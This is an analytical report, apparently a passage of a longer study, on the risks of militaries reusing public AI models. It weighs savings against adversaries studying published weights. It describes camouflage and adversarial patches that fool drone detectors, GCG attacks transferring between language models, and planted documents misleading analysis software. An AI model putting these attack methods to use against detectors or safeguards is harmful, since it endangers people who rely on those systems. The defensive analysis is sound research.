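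In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the tactic at a public event, saying that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was giving an unclassified example of how computer vision fails, and did not cite a test or say that any missile had missed because of tyres. The remark therefore does not confirm Russia's purpose, although The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated it as confirmation.

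Even if the tactic worked as The War Zone believes, it required little knowledge. The Russian air force had to know that some Ukrainian missiles identify targets by comparing images, which is public information, and to guess that a plane covered in tyres would match badly. An image-matching seeker may not contain a neural network. The tyres would also have been a poor disguise against people, since analysts recognised the bombers in satellite photographs.

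Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and of a submarine at a naval base, probably to draw missiles towards empty concrete. A painted outline might fool a hurried human analyst as well as a missile's seeker, and it too does not depend on any particular model.

Moore was more concerned about how slowly the defender adapts. If retraining a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings takes six months, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. Secrecy about the model would not help much against this tactic, but letting soldiers label new pictures and retrain the model quickly would.

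### Striped trucks

In 2026, Russian forces began painting trucks with black and white stripes. The Russian news site www1.ru described a KAMAZ truck striped from its cab to its wheels in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), and said the stripes were meant to counter the optics of the Hornet. This US-made attack drone reportedly costs $6,000, and Ukraine has used it against supply trucks far behind the front.

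The stripes are the closest thing to a public case of camouflage aimed at a particular AI-assisted weapon. The reports connect them to the Hornet drone, but none identifies the drone's detection model or states whether it came from a public file.

Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told the broadcaster RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin made the same point to the broadcaster about trucks that no longer look like the ones a model learned from. By this explanation, someone painting stripes on a truck needs to know only that the enemy's software learned from pictures of ordinary trucks, which is true of nearly any detector.

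The laboratory evidence gives this explanation some support. In the digital tests on street images, a random pattern on a car's roof caused most of the drop in YOLOv3's performance, although the ordinary printed design in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues had very little effect. Stripes cover the whole vehicle, so they might have a larger effect than either. Nobody has published a comparison of how often Hornets detect striped and plain trucks.

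Stripes could also make a truck easier to hit. Humphreys noted that a person can recognize a striped truck at once, and the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators. The Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it. If the software fails to flag a striped truck, an alert operator can still select it, and a simple tracker may then follow the high-contrast stripes more easily than dull green paint. Stripes probably protect a truck most when one operator is watching several drones and relying on the software to flag targets.

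Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians can change the pattern. RFE/RL reported that a truck with black and white swirls had already appeared. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology initiative, said that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was adapting, but would not give specifics.

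Public knowledge of the detector could still have influenced the choice of pattern. A Russian engineer might have tried a dozen patterns on a downloaded YOLO model, or on a captured Hornet, and picked the best. An outside observer could not tell from the trucks whether this had happened or a soldier had simply copied the pattern from zebras.

### No public case of an exploited component

None of these accounts, and apparently no other public one, describes an army that identified a public model in an enemy weapon and built a deception around it. The attackers who doctored the AlpineQuest app exploited soldiers' reliance on a known product, but they did so by tampering with it, and the case involved no AI.

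How much this silence means depends on how likely such a case would be to become known. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking it equally likely that some army has or has not exploited a public model, and let q be the chance that exploitation would stay hidden. If nothing has come to light, the probability that it has happened is

q/(1 + q).

The probability falls only from 50 to 47 percent if exploitation would stay hidden 90 percent of the time, but to 17 percent if it would stay hidden 20 percent of the time.

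There are good reasons to think that q is high. An army that found a pattern enemy drones failed to detect would want to keep using it, and publicity would prompt the enemy to retrain the drones' models. If the enemy noticed the weakness, it would not want to publicize it either. It might not notice, because a drone that fails to detect a truck flies on, and one that crashes may destroy its records.

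Even a developer who recovered the video might attribute the failure to another cause. CSIS lists jamming, fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense urban surroundings among the conditions that already hamper target recognition. If a detector often misses trucks in fog, a few more misses will not arouse much suspicion.

Exploitation may really be rare, because simpler methods are available. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial patch is a realistic threat only where no simpler method works as well. For example, covering a stop sign with a plastic sheet can make a self-driving car miss it. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator whatever detector it carries, and an inflatable tank can fool a person into wasting a missile. An army with these tools may never have tried to find out which YOLO version its enemy uses. That would explain the lack of reported attacks without showing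 that a model-specific attack would fail.

Such attacks have also had little time to matter. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on people. A pattern that blinds a detector is of little use against a drone whose pilot picks the target. Attacking the detector is more useful against drones such as the V2U, which apparently flies without a link to an operator, so the record up to 2025 is a poor guide to the next few years.

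Even if an army were known to have exploited an enemy's AI system, it could be hard to tell whether public components had helped, because an army that has captured the final weights can ignore the public model. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard AI software, which makes it hard to reverse engineer. If the encryption holds, an enemy has more reason to use the public model the developer started from.

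Analysts could look for some evidence without access to either army's secrets. They could run clear photographs of the striped trucks through many public detectors, then repeat the test with the stripes digitally replaced by plain green paint or other bold patterns. If the real stripes lowered the accuracy of one family of detectors far more than the substitutes did, but had little more effect than the substitutes on the other detectors, somebody probably designed the stripes with that family in mind.

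## Assessments of cost, speed and lost secrecy

A developer who builds on public components saves money and time from the start, whereas the lost secrecy does no harm until an adversary exploits it. There is no public case of an adversary doing so, so an army has to weigh savings that are visible but poorly documented against a loss that nobody has measured.

### What reuse saves

The clearest figures are for training costs. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent $600 to produce a model able to follow instructions, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. Elbaum presents this as distillation, but the Stanford team also started from Llama's published weights, so $600 is roughly what a developer pays after someone else has paid to train the base model.

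That is a saving of more than 99 percent, but $81,400 is a small sum for a defence ministry. The saving is far larger for the most capable models, which Elbaum says cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing to train from scratch. Few armies could pay that for one model, and even fewer could pay it again each time commercial developers surpassed it.

Detectors are much cheaper. The developer of Voron, the Ukrainian detector that had not yet flown, fine-tuned YOLOv8 on a free cloud service in about seven hours. Public weights probably save such a developer more in data than in computing, because a model that already recognises trucks needs fewer labelled pictures to learn to recognise tanks.

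Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many months commercial and open-source components save a military project. *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), a memo from the Department of Defense's chief information officer, lists several benefits of public code but does not quantify them: there is usually no licence fee for each user, other users share the maintenance, and engineers can try the software with little paperwork. CSIS, in its 2024 brief on open models, asked for a quantitative study of costs and urged the Pentagon to record where its systems use such models.

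Gains from autonomy are easy to mistake for gains from reuse. CSIS's study of Ukraine's autonomous drones reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of each range, an army needs about 1.3 drones per successful strike instead of 6.7. These figures compare drones that steer themselves with drones steered by pilots, not public detectors with private ones, and many of the drones may have no detector at all. The gain from reuse is only the months it saved in getting such drones to the front.

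Public components also make it easier to change suppliers. CSIS argues that any competent contractor can retune and maintain an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor. As a precedent, it cites the US Army's Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one because it did not fully meet the modular design requirements, and chose a vendor that provided all the technical data needed for maintenance.

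The price difference, about 5 percent of the programme, suggests how much a military customer may pay to avoid depending on one contractor. But the Army obtained the aircraft's data under a contract and did not need the manufacturer to publish it. The Army could in principle buy a model's weights on similar terms, which would let companies compete to maintain the model without giving adversaries a copy.

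In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic, a major AI supplier whose models ran in its classified systems. The two had fallen out because Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is contesting the designation in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September. Work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute.

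ChatGPT and Grok, the replacements Michael named, are also commercial services, so a military can have backup suppliers without using published weights. But there are few closed suppliers to choose from. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88 percent of US companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so benefits from concern about this concentration.

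Familiar tools also make it easier to find staff. Voron's developer was a self-taught 19-year-old, and researchers in both Ukraine and Russia have worked with YOLO detectors. The same familiarity helps the adversary, whose engineers need no special training to experiment with the other side's starting model.

### Private, open or closed models

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. Their best argument concerns traceability, the practice in safety-critical engineering of documenting everything that goes into a product. Commercial models learn from huge collections of web data, which outsiders can poison, and from the ratings of workers whom a military customer cannot trace. Checking that a downloaded model matches the publisher's file does not detect poisoned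 training data. A military that trained its own model could at least keep records of the data and of the people who labelled it.

The argument is weaker against an adversary who only studies a genuine model. Khlaaf and colleagues, citing other research, say it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. If that were true, an attack designed on a public model would also fool a private one, and insulation would give little protection. In the experiments on language models, inputs made on the wrong base model rarely worked with an older method but often did with a newer one, so a private model would stop some attackers and only hinder others.

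Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still make mistakes and that adversaries could still extract information from their answers. The risk of extraction should be lower on a classified network, where outsiders see few answers. They recommend assessing whether militaries can build such models without commercial sources and whether the results would be more accurate. The answer may depend on the task. They note that small models built for one military purpose can outperform general ones, and a military can afford to build its own detector but not its own rival to ChatGPT.

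CSIS favours a varied supply of open models. It cites competition between contractors, and stresses that a military can run such models on its own computers without sending classified questions to a vendor or certifying the vendor's systems. It also expects public scrutiny to reveal vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) cites the record of open-source software, which already supports systems used by the US military.

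That record is only partly relevant to trained models, whose weaknesses are harder to repair than mistakes in code. If an adversary finds such a weakness first, others may never hear of it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This may be right about security overall, since closed services have risks too. But published weights let an attacker compute attacks privately, and CSIS's brief does not weigh that risk against the savings.

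Marks (2026), a retired major general who commanded the US Army Intelligence Center, argues in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* that dependence on closed models is the greater danger. Vendors can change a model, rewrite its rules or restrict access overnight, and Marks thinks no commander would accept such a single point of failure in a weapon or a communications network. A military can run an open-weight model on its own computers, inspect it and keep it working even if the vendor objects.

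Events in 2026 support part of this case. The dispute with Anthropic forced the Pentagon to migrate its systems. Lawfare also describes a US decision, since reversed, to place export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, the first such controls on a model rather than chips. An ally that relied on an American model could lose access even if it had no dispute with the vendor.

A second closed supplier would reduce that danger, and Marks also favours using several companies. Published weights offer more protection, because no vendor or government can take back a file that the customer already has. But Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A military that chooses open weights to secure its own access therefore accepts that adversaries can permanently keep copies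 too.

The nationality of the models complicates Marks's advice. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If the US military built on one of these, China might know more about it than the published weights reveal, because the developer has the training data, the training settings and perhaps unreleased versions, and Beijing could ask for them. Marks wants the United States to develop more open-weight models, which would avoid this problem.

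The supply of Chinese models may also shrink. The Washington think tank CNAS's commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses draft Chinese export controls that signalled a possible retreat from open release. CNAS (2026) also noted a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect basic models to remain free, the most capable to face a security review, and the most sensitive to stay in China.

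Such controls could prevent foreign armies from getting later versions of the models, though copies they have already downloaded would still work. A Russian developer who had built on Qwen might then keep the same base model for longer, giving Ukraine more time to study it. If Beijing counts small models for drones as basic, the controls would probably affect them less than large language models.

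### What the Pentagon's rules cover

The Pentagon's 2022 memo sets the order of preference as "Adopt, Buy, Create". Programmes should first adopt existing government or open-source software, then consider buying a proprietary product, and write their own only if nothing on the market is adequate. The memo raises two fundamental concerns about open-source software, that outsiders could plant malicious code in it and that the department could reveal its own innovations by sharing code carelessly. It does not discuss the risk of an adversary studying a genuine public component to find its weaknesses.

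The memo recommends keeping innovations in separate modules to protect them. This works well for ordinary software, where a secret program can run beside a public one without revealing anything. It works less well inside a neural network, because an attack on the public backbone can also mislead the private task layers that depend on it.

The memo also warns against creating a version of a public project that only the department uses, because the department would then have to maintain it alone. For a detector, this advice can conflict with security. Fine-tuned weights are a private version, and an attack prepared on the public weights may fail against them. The memo was written about source code, so applying its advice to weights would go beyond its purpose.

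The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September, keeps the preference for reuse. It lists six risks to consider before choosing an outside component: poor long-term support, an untrustworthy source, insecure subcomponents, weak security practices by the developer, a lack of ways to verify the file, and foreign influence. A genuine YOLO model from Ultralytics could pass all six checks and still help an adversary design camouflage. The instruction requires adversarial security testing, but it lists only software such as code repositories and running applications as things to test, so a programme manager could meet the requirement without testing the detector on images designed to fool it.

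### Replacement at commercial velocity

In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) wrote that system architectures "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity" and that vendors should be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. It also wants to release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". The Department of Defense (2025) had announced a similar aim the previous March.

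Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) calls the memo's clause on replacement a relatively innocuous continuation of existing policy on modular design. In practice, the clause requires interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to install a part without the main contractor's help. The memo does not require the new part to have different weaknesses from the old one.

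That difference largely determines how long a countermeasure lasts. Suppose the military replaces a model every T months, and an adversary's countermeasure has a chance r of surviving each replacement. It works for the first interval, has a chance r of working through the second, r² of working through the third, and so on. If the adversary introduces it just after a replacement, its average life is

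T(1 + r + r² + …) = T/(1 − r).

| Months between replacements | Chance of surviving each replacement | Average life in months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

In this illustration, replacing a model every month with a close relative achieves no more than replacing it twice a year with a very different one. The formula probably understates the problem, because it uses the same chance of a countermeasure surviving for every replacement. A countermeasure that still works after one replacement by a close relative probably exploits a weakness common to the family, so it is more likely to survive the next.

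An adversarial patch may well still work after a developer updates the model, since patches often transferred between YOLO versions in the laboratory. In the ship detection tests, however, changing the model's size could cut a patch's success by more than half. A developer may therefore sometimes get more protection from changing a model's size or design than from installing the next release.

Before an update, the developer can check whether the new model is still vulnerable to known countermeasures. Engineers could keep photographs of striped trucks, copies of captured patches and examples of planted documents, and test every proposed successor on them. If a successor fails on the same examples, the countermeasure still works, however quickly the update arrived. But the January memo lists obstacles in testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove. It also says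 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. If programmes skip such a test to save time, they may replace models often without making the enemy's countermeasures less effective.

Replacement has been slower than the 30-day target. In June 2026, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that the company expected to launch ChatGPT on the military's chatbot site in early July. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, dates the launch to 31 August, after months of security testing. The delay alone, about eight weeks, was nearly twice the target. A first approval presumably takes longer than an update from an approved vendor, so later versions may arrive faster. Weapons updates may take longer, since each one has to reach every unit.

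Even if the military meets the 30-day target, an adversary with an ordinary account could test a model weeks before soldiers receive it, because the 30 days begin when the vendor releases the model to the public. If the model has open weights, the adversary can begin computing attacks on the day of release. Private retraining and instructions may make the military version different from the base model, which the adversary could already have studied.

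Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaisons inside leading AI companies to learn what their next models could do. When the liaisons identified a breakthrough, the company would give the military a period of exclusive access before releasing the model to the public. During that period, soldiers could use a model that no adversary could query or copy, and developers could fine-tune it on fresh battlefield data.

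The advantage would last only until the public version appeared and adversaries could study it, and the company would lose sales in the meantime. The exclusive period would also have to be longer than the Pentagon's own testing, or it would expire before soldiers had the model. A short period might protect a single operation, but not a system that stays in service for years. However, Elbaum is mainly concerned that rivals will catch up in capability, and even a brief lead could help against that. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

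### What encryption can protect

*Accelerated Mission Software* requires software to address encryption of stored and transmitted data, using algorithms validated under a federal standard. It does not specifically mention model weights. Ukrainian developers already encrypt the AI software on their drones, according to CSIS's study of Ukraine.

A detector normally cannot run on encrypted weights. The drone stores the weights encrypted, and its processor decrypts them into working memory when the detector starts, so the key has to be on board during flight. If the operator loads the key before launch and it is erased when the power fails, an enemy who recovers the wreck finds only the encrypted file. A key stored permanently in a chip is more convenient, but a well-equipped laboratory might extract it.

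Successful encryption hides the final weights, the confidence threshold and the tracker's settings, but it cannot hide the public model the developer started from. How much it protects a reused model therefore depends on how much better attacks work with the final weights than with the public ones. In the tests of the GCG method on language models, encrypting the final weights would have prevented more than half of the successful attacks. In the vision tests by Zheng and colleagues, however, attacks computed on the public model alone succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Access to the final weights could have raised that rate by less than ten percentage points, so encrypting them would have protected very little.

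Encryption protects a privately trained model more than one built on a public model, because an enemy who cannot read the file has no public base model to attack instead. An enemy who captures a working drone can still show it pictures and watch which ones it locks on to. This would be slow, but it would test the fielded system directly. A developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would encrypt the weights and still test the system as if the enemy had read them.

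### Keeping public code up to date

Public components also need maintenance, and AI is adding to the work. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The model also found decades-old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Anyone with a capable model can search public code in this way. Once a flaw becomes public, systems running the old version remain vulnerable until someone updates them.

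The danger of a flaw depends on whether an attacker can reach it. Exploiting a flaw in video software usually requires a specially made file. A drone that processes only its own camera's footage would rarely receive such a file, but an intelligence system that opens videos from social media might receive one every day. The army may reasonably update the intelligence system at once and wait until the next batch of drones to fix the flaw in them.

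An army also has to know where the faulty code is. The Department of Defense's *Accelerating Secure Software*, a memo to senior leaders, said that the department could not adequately see where its software came from. Another department memo said that slow authorisation often delays critical capabilities. *Accelerated Mission Software* therefore requires a machine-readable list of the components in each system, including components inside other components. With this list, staff can quickly find every system that uses a vulnerable version of FFmpeg.

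An adversary that stole a list would not have to identify the components itself. The instruction directs officials to mark and protect lists that contain sensitive information, but it also calls for lists to be easy to find and reuse across the department. Wider sharing speeds up repairs but gives a spy more places to look. The instruction also requires records of the AI models and datasets used to "generate or test software". It is unclear whether that wording covers a detector that a contractor fine-tuned for a drone.

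Private code has flaws too, and the department must find and repair them itself. The cost of reusing public code is therefore only the difference between maintaining it and maintaining private code. Reuse may save money if outside volunteers and companies do most of the repairs, but the saving shrinks when a contractor alters the public code so much that the standard updates no longer fit. Updating the code also does not fix a trained model's weaknesses, because the fine-tuned weights stay the same.

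### An illustrative break-even calculation

These gains and costs fit into a simple inequality. Reuse pays if

mv + s > paL.

On the left, m is the number of months by which reuse brings delivery forward, v is the value of having the system for one more month, and s is the money saved after maintenance. On the right, p is the chance that an adversary attempts to exploit the public component, a is how much the component adds to the attempt's chance of success, and L is the loss if it succeeds. v, s and L can be in any common unit, such as millions of dollars.

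Suppose reusing a component gains 12 months worth 2 each and saves another 6. The adversary has a 0.5 chance of trying, the component raises the adversary's chance of success by 0.4, and the army would lose 100 if the adversary succeeded.

| Case | Gain from reuse | Expected loss | Does reuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 12 × 2 + 6 = 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 | Yes |
| Loss doubled to 200 | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 40 | No |
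| Loss doubled, countermeasure lasts half as long | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 | Yes |

The last row assumes that damage is proportional to how long the countermeasure works. This is reasonable for camouflage that saves a few trucks each week, but wrong for an enemy who needs to hide a column of tanks for only one night, because replacing the model a week later would not undo the damage.

The result depends heavily on the time saved, which nobody has measured. With the other starting values unchanged, reuse has to save more than seven months to be worthwhile. If private development would take only four months longer, the gain falls to 14 and reuse is no longer worthwhile.

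The added chance of 0.4 is probably pessimistic. It should be the difference in success between an adversary who has the right public component and one who has to use a substitute. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, having the exact backbone raised the success of an image attack by roughly 20 to 45 percentage points. In the GCG tests on language models, attacks built on the right base model succeeded 13 percentage points more often than those built on unrelated models. With an added chance of 0.13, the expected loss is 6.5 if the loss is 100 and 13 if it is 200, so reuse is the better choice in both cases. In the desert trial by Hartnett and colleagues, no patch worked even on the model it was designed for, which would make the added chance zero. None of these figures measures success against a complete military system.

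An army can also reuse a public component and pay to make it harder to attack, for instance by retraining it further or combining unlike models. If reuse saves 30 compared with private development but adds a 0.4 chance of losing 100, the expected loss of 40 exceeds the saving. A defence that halves the added chance to 0.2 cuts the expected loss to 20, so reuse is worthwhile if the defence costs less than 10. Strengthening a public model may therefore be cheaper than developing a private one.

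An average can still mislead if one failure would be catastrophic. Every unit with the same model may fail on the same pattern, so the losses could come all at once rather than over several years. A commander who could not survive such a failure should give it more weight than it has in the calculation.

### Drones, air defence and intelligence analysis

The case for reusing commercial and open-source components is clearest for expendable drones. In wartime, each month of earlier delivery is valuable, and an attacker that misses a truck usually loses little more than the drone and the chance to hit that truck. Because drones are used up quickly, a manufacturer can install a new AI model in each batch without recalling earlier drones. The adversary also has to make any pattern meant to fool the model work on real vehicles at a distance, which has proved difficult in trials.

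If an army bought tens of thousands of drones with identical software and no link to an operator, a single pattern that reliably fooled the software could protect many vehicles before the next batch arrived. Putting different detectors in different batches would limit how many drones one pattern could fool, but engineers would have more models to test and maintain.

Air defence systems stay in service for much longer. Aldrich, Tsang and Mckenney write in *Three-part Harmony for Program Managers Who Just Don't Get It, Yet* that US defence systems typically operate for decades. A year gained at the start matters less over such a long service life, and an adversary has years to study a component that nobody replaces. A missile that the system fails to recognise could hit an airbase or a city. Because the possible loss is so large, reuse may not be worthwhile even if it only slightly raises the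 adversary's chance of success.

Little is publicly known about which AI models air defence systems contain. Many of these systems rely on radar, and a backbone pretrained on photographs is a less natural starting point for radar data. An army could reasonably use public components for maintenance records or displays, and use private radar data to train the model that identifies threats. Modular design would let it replace that model during the system's life, but each replacement would need more testing than one in a cheap drone.

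Intelligence analysis has the most to gain from commercial models, because few armies could afford to train a comparable language model themselves. Limiting commercial tools may also greatly reduce a military's productivity, although this rests on one person's estimate. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, which did not let the official build AI agents or use the tool inside email.

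Adversaries can reach systems that analyze documents more easily than a drone's detector, since a planted document arrives exactly as they wrote it. But analysts can compare the document with other reports, and a server can run several different models to check one another. Engineers can also update a central server much faster than thousands of weapons. These safeguards work only if someone has time to use them. If software turns a public post into a targeting report and an officer approves the strike within minutes, a misleading summary could do as much harm as a fooled weapon.
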